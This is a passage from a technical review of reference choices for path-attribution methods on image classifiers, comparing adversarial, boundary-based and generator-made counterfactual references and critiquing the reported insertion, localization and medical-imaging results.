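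The identity does not carry over even for the first step. Suppose there are two false classes, and for some pixel the gradients of their probabilities are 0.5 and −0.1. The gradient for the true class is then −0.4. The first run raises the pixel by 0.05 and credits it with 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. The second run lowers it by 0.05 and credits it with −0.02. These credits cancel, so the pixel has no credit after the first step, although the probability of the true class depends on it.

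Without the signs and the normalization, the credits in the first step would be proportional to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and −0.4 × 0.1 = −0.04. These add up to 0.16, the square of the true-class gradient, which matches the pattern of squared weights in the linear model. Using signs breaks this pattern because it weights every false class equally, whereas in the identity the classes with the largest gradients dominate.

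Sampling widens the gap, because a random sample of 20 of ImageNet's 999 false classes includes the model's second choice only about 2% of the time. Pan and colleagues reply that many comparisons share information, since what separates a Labrador from a cat also separates a shepherd dog from a cat. Their maps change little once the sample has about ten classes, which is evidence that the average is stable but doesn't show that it explains the true class better than any other summary would.

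### Insertion and deletion scores

Pan and colleagues scored their maps on 1,000 ImageNet images. For the insertion score, they started from a blank image, restored the pixels from highest attribution to lowest, and averaged the predicted probability along the way, so a higher score is better. For the deletion score, they removed pixels from the original image in the same order, so a lower score is better.

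On the image classifier InceptionV3, Adversarial Gradient Integration scored 0.561 on insertion, against 0.294 for integrated gradients with a black reference. It did worse on deletion, where lower is better, scoring 0.048 against 0.032. Pan and colleagues discount very small deletion scores because removing pixels can act like an adversarial attack.

The plain gradient, which uses no reference or path, poses a bigger problem for this view. It scored 0.537 on insertion and 0.036 on deletion, achieving about nine tenths of the new method's improvement over integrated gradients with a single gradient computation. With 10 sampled classes instead of 20, the new method scored 0.532, slightly below the plain gradient. The new method had a larger lead on ResNet152, another classifier, where it scored 0.503 against 0.407.

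A later comparison gives a different picture of the plain gradient. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, scored 12 methods on 1,000 ImageNet images, including a method of their own called AttEXplore++ and the boundary-based integrated gradients of Wang and colleagues. The results for the same type of network were:

| Method | Insertion, Pan and colleagues | Deletion, Pan and colleagues | Insertion, Zhu and colleagues | Deletion, Zhu and colleagues |
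|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.537 | 0.036 | 0.198 | 0.030 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.294 | 0.032 | 0.227 | 0.027 |
| Boundary-based integrated gradients | – | – | 0.357 | 0.036 |
| Adversarial Gradient Integration | 0.561 | 0.048 | 0.423 | 0.042 |
| AttEXplore++ | – | – | 0.534 | 0.050 |

Both papers rank Adversarial Gradient Integration above integrated gradients on insertion and below it on deletion, so that pattern is fairly credible. Their scores for the plain gradient differ by a factor of 2.7. Implementation details, such as whether pixels are ranked by the gradient's size or its signed value, could produce a difference like this. Given this discrepancy, small leads are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

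### Straight lines from the boundary

Wang and colleagues start from the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is linear within each one. The gradient at an input is perpendicular to the boundary the network would have if the linear function in that input's region applied everywhere. The real boundary may lie in another region and run in a different direction, in which case the gradient isn't perpendicular to it.

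Their first remedy, the boundary-based saliency map, takes the gradient at the nearest input that the model classifies differently. This gives the direction of only one real piece of the boundary, and even a small network has many pieces near any input. Their second remedy, boundary-based integrated gradients, uses that nearest input as the reference for ordinary integrated gradients. The straight line from the reference to the original input crosses several regions, and each region's gradient counts in proportion to the length of the line inside it.

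They tested both on 1,500 images in which a human-drawn box marks the object. The localization score measures the overlap between the box and the pixels with positive attributions. A second score is the share of all positive attribution that falls inside the box. The third looks only inside the box and asks what percentage of the attribution there, by total size, is positive. For a standard ResNet50 the results were:

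| Method | Localization | Positive attribution inside the box | Attribution inside the box that is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary-based integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0.54 | 87% |
| Boundary-based saliency map | 0.33 | 0.47 | 50% |
| Adversarial Gradient Integration | 0.33 | 0.48 | 58% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.50 | 51% |
| Plain gradient | 0.33 | 0.47 | 50% |
| SmoothGrad (average gradient over noisy copies) | 0.34 | 0.55 | 50% |

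The jump from 51% to 87% is by far the largest effect but the least informative. The nearest boundary point lies in the direction in which the score falls fastest, so nearly every variable has moved in the direction that lowers it. Multiplying that movement by the gradient gives a positive number almost automatically, as in the tests of Morasso and colleagues.

The boundary-based saliency map supports this explanation. It uses the same boundary point but does not multiply by the movement, and its figure is 50%. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the choice of reference accounts for part of the high percentage, but they suggest a more favourable reason, that a boundary reference filters out noise.

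The other two scores are closer to what we want to know, and the gains on them are small. SmoothGrad, which uses no reference, does as well on the second. The localization score also rises when a map simply has more positive pixels. With a box that filled half the picture, a map unrelated to the object would score 0.38 if 61% of its pixels were positive.

The paper's best evidence is a single picture of a black dog and a white dog, which the network labels "Labrador retriever". Integrated gradients with a black reference assigns positive attributions to the white dog and a mixture of positive and negative ones to the black dog. The boundary-based version assigns most of the credit to the black dog. Wang and colleagues then removed each dog separately. The prediction changed to "English foxhound" without the black dog and stayed the same without the white dog. This tests the explanation against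 the model's behaviour, which comparing it with a human-drawn box cannot do. But one picture is very little evidence, and the test doesn't show whether the black dog's credit went to the right pixels.

Pan and colleagues disagree with Wang and colleagues about the path between the input and the reference. When Pan and colleagues replaced their curved path with a straight line from the same adversarial examples, they found that the high attributions scattered instead of gathering on the object. Wang and colleagues use a straight line and report sharper maps than Pan and colleagues' method, Adversarial Gradient Integration. But this comparison can't show which path is better, because the references differ too. Wang and colleagues search for the nearest boundary point, while Pan and colleagues move towards random classes.

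### Changing how the search works

Several later or parallel methods keep the idea of moving the input towards another class but change the way they move it.

In *IG²*, Zhuo and Ge (2024) change the explained image step by step so that its activations in the network's second-to-last layer approach those of a real image from another class. The final image is the reference, and the steps toward it form the path along which they add up the gradients. They do not limit how far the image may move, and they say the endpoint is neither an adversarial attack nor a counterfactual in the usual sense, since both must stay close to the original.

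They also ran the experiment needed to address the dispute over paths, using maps of faulty silicon wafers on which experts had marked the fault. On the usual measure of agreement with the experts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, a black reference with a straight line scored 0.732. Their own reference with a straight line scored 0.845, and adding their curved path raised this only to 0.849. On a score similar to insertion, switching to their reference raised the result only from 0.829 to 0.842, while adding the curved path raised it to 0.898. At least on this dataset, then, the reference matters more than the path for finding the fault, but not for the insertion-type score.

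On ImageNet, IG² scored 0.805 for agreement with human annotations, against 0.536 for integrated gradients with a black reference. The comparison leaves out Adversarial Gradient Integration and boundary-based integrated gradients, so it doesn't show whether aiming at a real image works better than crossing the nearest boundary. Zhuo and Ge claim that their reference stays close to realistic images, unlike the output of an ordinary attack, but their objective requires only that the network's activations match, not that the reference be realistic.

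Zhu and colleagues argue that decision boundaries are often rough because the training samples lie far from them, so the smallest perturbation that crosses a boundary is fragile. They prefer perturbations that would also cross the boundaries of other networks, and they use existing attacks designed to fool several networks at once. At each step, they multiply the change in the image by the gradient of the model's loss, then add up the results.

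The insertion score depended heavily on the choice of attack. Across nine attacks, it ranged from 0.395 to 0.534 on Inception-v3 and from 0.396 to 0.636 on MaxViT-T, a newer type of network. Changing the random seed made little difference. AttEXplore++ uses whichever of the two strongest attacks suits the network, which somewhat inflates its results because the same scores are used to choose the attack and to compare methods. Even so, SmoothGrad did slightly better on MaxViT-T, with 0.643 against 0.637.

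One of those two attacks computes integrated gradients at every step of its search. Integrated gradients need a reference, so the attack still requires choosing one, which the adversarial approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

Zhu and colleagues also warn that Adversarial Gradient Integration may focus too much on sensitivity to small perturbations and neglect what matters in normal inputs, though they don't test this directly. They prefer perturbations that work on several networks, which is a reasonable response because a pattern peculiar to one network is less likely to carry information about the label. But an explanation of a single network should also cover the patterns peculiar to it.

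Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, use the perturbation itself as the explanation and ask why it doesn't concentrate on the object. Part of the answer is that tiny changes to many pixels add up. Another part, they suggest, is that some changes grow enormously as they pass through the layers of a deep network. They therefore penalize changes in the intermediate layers, and look for the image x′ that minimizes

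(M(x′) + 2)² + 10,000 × Σ ‖Cₗ(x′) − Cₗ(x)‖² + ‖x′ − x‖²

M is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, so the first term pushes the image across the boundary. Cₗ is the output of layer l, and the sum runs over a chosen set of layers. The map shows each pixel's squared change, after blurring.

The new perturbations were still invisible, but they were concentrated on the object. Elliott and colleagues drew a box around the largest highlighted region in each of 2,000 ImageNet images and counted how often it failed to match the true box. The failure rate was 46% without the penalty on the layers and 43% with it. Multiplying the perturbation by the gradient reduced the rate to 41%, compared with 44% for integrated gradients. The team chose the layers using the first 1,000 images, apparently half of the same test set, so some of the gain may come from tuning.

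An ordinary adversarial perturbation, once blurred, located objects about as well (46% failure rate) as established methods such as Grad-CAM (48%). So adversarial perturbations are more related to the object than they look pixel by pixel.

### What somebody still has to choose

Pan and colleagues' algorithm produces a reference that depends on its settings, although they present the method as not relying on a choice of reference. It does spare the user from picking an image by eye. Zhuo and Ge openly call the reference "a major hyperparameter" and report that their maps are sensitive to its class. Maps made with references from closely related classes agreed better with human annotations on pictures with distracting objects (0.905 against 0.864), while unrelated classes did better on plain backgrounds (0.781 against 0.755).

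The search algorithm matters because nobody can compute the nearest boundary point of a large network exactly in reasonable time. Wang and colleagues ran up to three attacks on each image and kept the closest result. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, adding a second attack cut the average distance from 0.412 to 0.120, so the first attack's results were on average more than three times as far away as necessary. On ImageNet, the second attack made almost no difference, but with the standard ResNet50 the search found a differently classified input for only 72.1% of the images. For the rest, the method used the last point of the failed search, which the network still assigned to the original class.

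Step size has a similar effect in Adversarial Gradient Integration. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and have a root mean square of 0.5, a single signed step of 0.05 is 10% of the length of the image vector. The smallest class-changing perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured were 0.2% to 0.3%. Pan and colleagues define their reference as the closest adversarial example. Reaching a random class takes a larger change than reaching the easiest one, but steps of this size are still too large for the algorithm to come near that example. The algorithm also doesn't always reach an adversarial example, because it stops after 20 steps even if the class hasn't changed.

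Even a perfect search would not remove every choice, because two boundary points can be equally close. Wang and colleagues use the function min(x, y), the smaller of two variables, to argue that a curved path can treat interchangeable variables unequally, and they count the straight line as an advantage of their method. But their choice of reference can cause the same unequal treatment. Suppose a model predicts class A when min(x, y) is above 0.5, and the input is (1, 1). The nearest boundary points in Euclidean distance are (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5). Using the first as the reference gives all the credit to x, and using the second gives it all to y. A reference of (0, 0) would have given them equal credit.

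The user also has to choose a distance, as in the linear example. Euclidean distance treats a faint change spread across the sky and a stronger change to an elephant's trunk as equally large if the squared pixel changes add up to the same total. The penalty of Elliott and colleagues can rank them differently, depending on how each change affects the network's layers. A requirement that the changed picture look like a real animal of another species would also rank them differently.

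## The view that the reference should be a realistic input of another class

Some researchers want the reference to look like a real member of another class and otherwise resemble the input, because a person can usually describe how two such images differ. If a classifier labels a face "smiling" and the reference shows the same face with straight, closed lips, the mouth explains the label. An elephant photograph and its nearest adversarial neighbour, by contrast, differ by faint noise that nobody could describe.

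In *GANMEX*, Shih, Tien and Karnin (2020) require a reference that is realistic, close to the input, and assigned to the other class by the classifier. Without the realism requirement, an adversarial example would qualify. Without the closeness requirement, any photograph of the other class would qualify, and its background and camera angle would affect the attributions. Without the class requirement, the closest realistic image would be the input itself, which gives every pixel an attribution of zero.

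Pixels that match the reference get no credit. This was a defect of the black reference, but it is intended here because the reference should match the input everywhere except where the two classes differ.

Shih and colleagues want to explain why a model chose one class rather than a particular other one. In a model that sorts apples, oranges and bananas, an apple's round shape is a reason to call it an apple but not to prefer "apple" to "orange", so the attribution should go to its colour. They argue that keeping the black reference and explaining the difference between the apple and orange scores would change little, because the probability of "orange" probably stays near zero all the way from the black image to the apple. The attributions for "orange" are then close to zero, and subtracting them leaves nearly the same explanation as for "apple" alone.

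*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about medical images, where a disease can consist of something missing. Some swallowing disorders appear as low pressure in a recording from the gullet, and a collapsed lung can appear as a dark area in a chest X-ray. An all-zero reference gives the diseased region little credit, although that region should get the most. Geiger and colleagues keep the idea that the reference should lack something, but they argue that it should lack the disease and still show a plausible patient.

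Much of this literature uses "counterfactual" only for realistic images of this kind, although an adversarial example can also meet the wider definition.

### A generator trained with the classifier

The ideal reference, for Shih and colleagues, is the closest realistic image of the target class. The training set seldom contains a good one, because even the nearest training image tends to be far from the input when images have thousands of pixels. They therefore look for an image x̃ that minimizes

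‖x − x̃‖ − log R(x̃) − log Sₜ(x̃)

where R(x̃) is the probability that the image is realistic and Sₜ(x̃) is the classifier's probability for the target class t.

To estimate R, they use a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. Shih and colleagues start from StarGAN, whose generator takes an image and a class and returns a version of the image in that class. StarGAN normally trains its own network to check the class. They replace that network with the classifier they want to explain and keep its weights fixed. The generator's loss then has four parts:

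- how easily the discriminator detects that the new image is generated
- how little probability the classifier gives the target class
- how much of the original is lost when the generator translates the new image back to its first class
- how far the new image is from the original, as the sum of the absolute pixel changes

They added the last part because an image that translates back correctly can still be far from the original.

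An invisible adversarial perturbation would produce the required classifier output and add almost nothing to the fourth part of the loss. Only the discriminator can penalize it. The discriminator trains on the generator's images, so it can learn to detect a recurring pattern, but it is not guaranteed to.

### Searching a generator's codes

Another approach takes a finished generator and searches among the images it can produce. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, describe a very short algorithm:

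1. Encode the image as a short list of numbers, its code.
2. Decode the code into an image and compute the classifier's score.
3. Change the code slightly in the direction that raises the score of the desired class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the score reaches a chosen target.

This is an ordinary adversarial attack, except that it changes the generator's input code instead of the pixels. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has almost 200,000 input variables, while the code in the generator family they use for faces typically has 512. Most patterns of static have no code, so the search can't reach them.

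In one example, a network had misclassified a handwritten 6 as a 0. The search lengthened the stroke at the top left until the network classified the image as a 6. In another, the search turned a 4 into a 9 by curling and extending its left prong. These changes are easy to name, which is the benefit that supporters of this view expect from realistic references.

Goldwasser and Hooker also name the changes automatically. For each labelled property of a face, such as lipstick or glasses, a separate model predicts whether the property is present. The property's score is the prediction for the reference minus the prediction for the original. The scores are for named properties rather than input variables, and they cover only the properties labelled in the data set. One search changed the predicted gender by shortening a person's hair, but the data set has no label for hair length, so there was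 no score for this change and the nearest substitute was "wavy hair".

The search starts from the decoded image, which may differ from the photograph. Goldwasser and Hooker show three faces in which encoding and decoding alone altered the profile, the eyes or the hair. Comparing the photograph with the reference would show those differences even though the classifier did not influence them.

*Global Counterfactual Directions* describes a search that needs only the classifier's outputs. The search varies the code of a single image, records how the classifier's score changes, and trains a small network to predict the score from the code. That network's gradient gives a direction in the space of codes. In a collection of celebrity faces, moving along one direction flipped the predicted age group for 96% of the images, and moving along another flipped "smiling" for 97.5%. For five findings on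 chest X-rays, the rates ranged from 75% to 91%.

The same work builds on latent integrated gradients, which come from an earlier medical method. This technique moves in steps from the reference's latent code to the input's, decodes an image at each step, and averages the classifier's gradients over those images. A pixel's attribution is its average gradient times its total change, (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Because the decoded images may not lie on a straight line in pixel space, the attributions may not sum to the difference in the classifier's output between the input and the reference.

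The version for classifiers without accessible gradients has a more serious problem. It replaces the gradient for pixel i with the change in the score divided by the change in pixel i from one decoded image to the next. But all the pixels change at once, so the method uses the same change in score for every pixel. If a pixel moves in equal steps, its change cancels out, and its attribution equals the whole difference f(x) − f(x′), even if the classifier ignores that pixel.

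*Global Counterfactual Directions* presents an example in which the generator altered a hair clip and the eyes as well as the mouth, but the map gave nearly all the credit to the teeth and the tip of the nose. Under the formula, pixels can differ in credit only because they changed differently between the images, even though the result looks like a sensible correction.

### Turning an adversarial gradient into a visible change

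A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. Adding noise to a photograph and then removing it with the model produces a similar, clean photograph. The noise hides fine patterns, and the model restores them only if it has learned to produce them. This process therefore tends to remove adversarial patterns, so a search for an image of another class has to make larger and more natural changes.

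Classifiers trained on clean images give unreliable gradients on noisy ones. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) review ways around this problem in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*. DiME, an early method, estimates a clean image at every step and needs around 1,800 steps for each counterfactual. DVCE combines the classifier's gradient with that of a robust model, which is trained so that small perturbations do not change its predictions.

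Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, object to this use of a robust model. When its gradient and the classifier's point in very different directions, DVCE relies mainly on the robust model's gradient. An observer may then mistake what the robust model has learned for what the classifier has learned.

Luu and colleagues' method uses no robust model. It first marks the region that matters most for the original class, using a heat map from an existing explanation method. A diffusion model then redraws that region over several rounds, and between rounds the method adjusts the code using the classifier's gradient for the desired class. Luu and colleagues set this gradient to zero outside the marked region. They prove that the resulting gradient is always less than 90 degrees from the full one, so a small enough step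 still moves towards the desired class.

In Luu and colleagues' example, an Egyptian cat becomes a Persian cat by growing longer and fluffier fur. They removed one other aid to the classifier, but their diffusion model still receives the name of the desired class as text. A model trained on captioned pictures already associates "Persian cat" with long fur, so the fur may come from the text rather than from the classifier.

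Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, place the diffusion model in front of the classifier. At each step, they add noise to the image, remove the noise, and pass the cleaned image to the classifier. They then follow the gradient of the combined system towards the desired class. They also penalize changes to what they call spurious factors, which correlate with the label without causing it. One of their examples is the shape of a traffic sign, as opposed to what is written on it.

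Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may rely on such factors, but they consider changes to them uninformative. This is reasonable if the purpose is to tell someone what would have to change in the world. But excluding these changes removes the most important cases for an engineer who wants to know what a classifier uses. The shape of the sign can be a feature whether or not it causes the label.

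### Counterfactual references for medical images

Geiger and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between generated references and the alternatives. One of their two methods uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a code and expand it again. The steps from input to attribution are:

1. Encode the image of the patient. For the pressure recordings and brain scans, the code has 512 numbers, compared with 262,144 pixels.
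2. Decode the code, run the classifier on the result, and change the code in the direction that raises the probability of "healthy".
3. Repeat step 2 until that probability reaches 99%, or for at most 50 steps. The last decoded image is the reference.
4. Compute ordinary integrated gradients with this reference.

Their definition requires a nearly neutral output at the reference, so 99% confidence in "healthy" goes well past neutral. They also omit any penalty for distance from the original, because the search starts close to it.

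The second method makes the reference with a diffusion model, without using the classifier. It adds noise to the image, then removes the noise with the model conditioned on the label "healthy". At each step, the model predicts the noise with and without this label, and the method multiplies the difference between the two predictions by 7 or 15. A final step blends the result with the original and restores the original wherever the change was weak.

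They tested both methods on 80 pressure recordings from a hospital in Munich, 263 chest X-rays with a collapsed lung, and 277 brain scans with tumours. Each image came with an outline of the diseased region. The table gives the share of attribution outside the outline (lower is better) and a precision-recall score for how well the ranking of pixels picks out the region (higher is better, at most 1).

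| Reference | Outside, pressure | Outside, X-ray | Outside, brain | Precision-recall, pressure | Precision-recall, X-ray | Precision-recall, brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Blurred input | 89% | 87% | 81% | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 50 random training images | 83% | 92% | 75% | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| One random healthy image | 83% | 94% | 75% | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
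| 50 random healthy images | 82% | 92% | 74% | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| IG² | 88% | 96% | 91% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Counterfactual, diffusion model | 75% | 85% | 60% | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Counterfactual, autoencoder | 72% | 88% | 61% | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.45 |

Ordinary healthy images make poor references. A single random one did worse than the all-zero image on X-rays and brain scans, and averaging over 50 still did worse on brain scans. A scan of another, healthy person is realistic and belongs to the right class, but it shows a different skull, so the comparison picks up differences in anatomy as well as the tumour. These results are good evidence for the closeness condition.

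The advantage over simple references is less consistent, and is clearest for the pressure recordings, where disease often means missing pressure. On X-rays, the blurred image was about as good as either counterfactual. On brain scans, where tumours are mostly bright, 65% of the attribution fell outside the outline with the all-zero reference, compared with 60% for the best counterfactual. Even the best maps placed most of their attribution outside the outline.

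Zhuo and Ge's IG², which tries to match the network's activations for a real image of another class, did badly on all three data sets. This suggests that matching activations cannot replace using a reference that resembles a healthy version of the same patient.

The outlines also mark where the disease is, which may differ from where the classifier looks for evidence. Geiger and colleagues checked this with an attribution map restricted to the outlined region. If the classifier relied mainly on that region, replacing pixels in the order of this map should lower its confidence quickly, but it did not do so consistently on any of the data sets. Either the classifier also uses information elsewhere, or the replacement pixels themselves disturb it, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations. In the first case, a map that stays inside the outline is incomplete.

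Geiger and colleagues add a theoretical argument based on a perfect counterfactual, which they define as a reference that has a neutral output and differs from the input only in the diseased pixels. The other pixels get zero attribution because they match the reference. They also prove that the attribution error is at most a constant times the distance between the reference used and the perfect counterfactual. However, a smaller upper limit does not guarantee a smaller error. If the tumour is small, the original image is very close to the perfect counterfactual, but using it as the reference would give every pixel zero attribution.

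A controlled experiment supports the claim better. Researchers inserted tumour-shaped objects into healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to detect them, so the untouched scan was the exact counterfactual. The scores gradually got worse as they moved the reference from that scan through the generated scans to the all-zero image. Here the inserted object was the only systematic difference between the classes, so its outline was also a much better guide to what the classifier had learned.

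### What a generator leaves out

The main objection to this view is that a generator can only make changes it has learned to make. If the classifier relies on a pattern the generator cannot vary, the search has to reach the other class through a different change, which will still look plausible. The explanation then describes the generator as well as the classifier. Shih and colleagues made this objection themselves against an earlier method that filled in parts of an image with a pre-trained generator, arguing that its maps had more to do with the generator than with the classifier.

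This can happen in the linear model with 401 input variables. The input scores 4, with 2 points from the first variable and 2 points from the other 400 together. Suppose a generator can vary the first variable but copies the small values of the other 400 unchanged. To bring the score to 0, the search must lower the first variable from 2 to −2. The first variable then gets all 4 points of credit, and the other 400 get none, although they supply half of the score.

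Now suppose the generator sets each of the 400 variables to 0, as an autoencoder might do with faint texture. The decoded input scores only 2 before the search begins, and the search only has to lower the first variable from 2 to 0. The reference is now the all-zero input, so the 400 variables get half the credit. The same classifier and search therefore give these variables 0% or 50% of the credit, depending on whether the generator copies or erases a pattern it cannot produce.

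Neither result depends on whether the 400 variables carry information about the label. A generator that copies them hides a feature if they do and only sensitivity to perturbation if they don't, and the explanations look the same in both cases.

The blending step in the diffusion method of Geiger and colleagues has an effect similar to copying. On X-rays and brain scans, it keeps the largest changes in full and a fraction of each smaller one, in proportion to its smoothed size. An area that changed a tenth as much as the most altered area keeps only a tenth of its change, and in a linear model its attribution would also shrink to a tenth, however strongly the classifier responds to it. Luu and colleagues similarly preserve everything outside their marked region, so a classifier that recognizes cats partly by the sofa would appear to rely only on the cat.

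### How far the replies reach

Defenders can check whether the classifier's output flips. Goldwasser and Hooker's algorithm runs until the output reaches its target, and *Global Counterfactual Directions* reports its success rate. This check rules out changes that matter only to the generator. It shows that the whole change is enough to alter the output, but not which part is responsible. A faint pattern accompanying a visible smile could cause most of the effect. The check also doesn't show that the change includes everything the classifier relied on. In the linear example, the output reaches the boundary in both cases.

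Another reply is that the classifier's gradient determines which changes get credit. Geiger and colleagues tested this by using the raw difference between the input and the autoencoder's reference as the explanation. On X-rays, 97% of that difference lay outside the outline, compared with 88% of the attributions computed from the same reference. On brain scans, the figures were 89% and 61%. The gradient therefore discounts many of the generator's unnecessary changes, but it cannot give credit for a change that the generator failed to make.

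Shih and colleagues also replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones, which should change an explanation of the classifier. They report that their references did better on this test than the usual ones, but that references from a generator trained without the classifier failed it. This is a good reason to involve the classifier in making the reference, although an explanation can depend on the classifier and still leave out much of what it uses.

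Using the classifier to make the reference brings back the risk of adversarial patterns, so Geiger and colleagues used the classifier's internal activations to check whether their references resemble real healthy images. On brain scans, the autoencoder's references closed 78% of the gap between diseased and healthy images, but on X-rays only 7%. However, an adversarial perturbation towards "healthy" can also make the activations look healthier, since the classifier computes its output from them. Activations from an unrelated network would have been a better test. Their diffusion method avoids this circularity because it makes the reference without the classifier, but it then requires a separate check that the reference flips the classifier's prediction.

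Another check, which takes little compute, is to run the classifier on the decoded input before the search begins. If the score has already dropped, as it did from 4 to 2 in the linear example, the generator has removed something the classifier uses. This check would not detect a pattern that the generator copies but cannot vary.

One can also treat the filter as part of the system being explained. The gradients of Qiao and colleagues describe the diffusion model and the classifier together, which would be appropriate if a company also cleaned every image this way before classifying it. Oueslati and colleagues build the classifier into the diffusion model, through a layer of named concepts that users can switch on and off. Their method needs no separate classifier that works on noisy images. They report that it flips predictions on celebrity faces at least as often as the methods they compare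 it with, while keeping the images closer to the originals. But it explains only the classifier built into the generator, so it would not help a hospital understand a different classifier it already uses.

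## Whether counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same thing

Someone who wants to explain a classifier's decision and someone who wants to fool the classifier can run the same search. Both want an input x′ that is close to the original input x and gets a different output, and both can find one by minimizing

(f(x′) − s)² + λ · d(x, x′)

Here, s is the desired score, d is a distance, and λ is the weight on the distance. According to *Counterfactual Training* (2026), researchers typically generate counterfactuals by solving some version of this problem, mostly by gradient descent. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, used a version of it to explain automated decisions to the people affected. They put the weight on the squared term instead, so raising their weight has the same effect as lowering λ.

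Wachter and colleagues also remark that an image altered by DeepFool, an attack that moves an input to the nearest boundary point when the model is linear, is "a counterfactual by a different name". Unless some property distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial examples, the warning of Sundararajan and colleagues against adversarial references applies to every reference found by searching for the nearest input classified differently. Such a property might make it possible to keep the counterfactuals as references and discard the adversarial examples.

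### The same step in a linear model

For a linear model with weights w and squared Euclidean distance, the solution takes a few lines. Let δ = x′ − x be the step and m = s − f(x) the required change in score. The quantity to minimize is then

(w·δ − m)² + λ‖δ‖²

Its gradient is zero when (w·δ − m)w + λδ = 0, so δ must be a multiple of w. Writing δ = a·w gives a‖w‖² − m + λa = 0, and therefore

δ = m·w / (λ + ‖w‖²)

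This step changes the score by m‖w‖²/(λ + ‖w‖²), which falls short of m for every positive λ. As λ goes to 0, the step tends to m·w/‖w‖². With a target score of 0, m is −f(x), and the limit is the DeepFool step, −f(x)·w/‖w‖².

In the model with 401 input variables, the score is 4 and ‖w‖² is 5. With λ = 5, the step is −0.4w, which lowers the score to 2. With λ = 0.05, the step is −0.792w, which lowers it to 0.04. The limit as λ approaches 0 is −0.8w. Because these steps are all parallel, the first variable's share of the attribution is 20% whichever step is used to produce the reference.

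Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, use this solution to prove limits on how far apart the outputs of an explanation method and an attack can be when the model is locally linear. The explanation method is that of Wachter and colleagues, and the attacks are DeepFool and one by Carlini and Wagner. They state that the difference disappears for a target score of 0 when λ takes the value

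λ* = ‖w‖² / (‖w‖² − 1)

λ* is meant to make the step reach the target score, but it doesn't. In the example λ* is 1.25, so the step is −4w/6.25 = −0.64w, and the score ends at 0.8 instead of 0. The preprint's appendix drops a factor of 1/λ when inverting a matrix, and λ* comes from the resulting formula. With the correct formula, no positive λ reaches the target. At λ = 0 the distance no longer counts, so every point on the decision boundary is a solution. The equivalence therefore holds only in the limit as λ approaches 0, though a small enough positive λ brings the two outputs arbitrarily close.

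For the Carlini and Wagner attack, the equivalence is stronger than Pawelczyk and colleagues claim. The attack minimizes ‖δ‖² plus c times a penalty that is proportional to the remaining score and is zero once the input crosses the boundary. They match it to the counterfactual by setting c to exactly |m|/‖w‖², which is 0.8 in the example, but any larger c gives the same point because the penalty is zero past the boundary.

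They also compare two methods that search a generator's latent codes: C-CHVAE, which produces realistic counterfactuals, and a method that produces "natural adversarial examples". The two methods minimize the same quantity if they use the same generator and encoder and the user holds no variables fixed. An attack therefore doesn't become an explanation just because its result has to be realistic.

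### Attacks and explanations on personal data

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared the methods on datasets of personal records, including Adult, which covers the income of 48,842 people, and COMPAS, which covers 10,000 defendants released on bail. For each person, every method searched for a change that would flip the prediction from unfavourable to favourable. The table gives the average rank correlation between the changes made by an explanation method and those made by an attack, for small neural networks. A value of 1 means the two methods rank the variables identically.

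| Attack | COMPAS, Wachter and colleagues' method | COMPAS, C-CHVAE | Adult, Wachter and colleagues' method | Adult, C-CHVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Natural adversarial examples | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

Each explanation method agrees closely with the attacks that search in the same way. The two explanation methods resemble different attacks, so whether the search uses a generator matters more than whether the method was designed to explain or to deceive. The values near 1 for the generator-based pair are expected because both methods used the same generator.

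These experiments show that the algorithms return similar inputs. An "adversarial example" here is whatever an attack algorithm returns. Pawelczyk and colleagues did not check what the correct prediction would be for a person with the altered features, so we can't tell whether the classifier gets these inputs wrong.

### Unrealistic inputs and meaningless variables

Wachter and colleagues suggest two reasons why adversarial images explain so little. Attacks usually make small changes to many variables, whereas a useful explanation changes only a few. The altered images also seem to lie slightly outside the "space of real-images", so they don't describe a world that could exist. Wachter and colleagues offer this second reason informally and say that counterfactuals will not be reliable explanations for natural images until researchers can better characterize such data.

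Their own experiment shows that unrealistic results aren't limited to images. A poor choice of distance produced them with only three variables, all of them meaningful. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race, which the data record as 0 or 1. They then searched for the smallest change, in squared Euclidean distance, that would make the predicted grade average. For one student, the search changed race from 0 to 0.9. When they allowed only 0 or 1, it lowered the same student's earlier grade average from 3.7 to an impossible −1.6. When they adjusted the distance for the spread of each variable, the search gave a believable 3.5 and put most of the change into the exam score.

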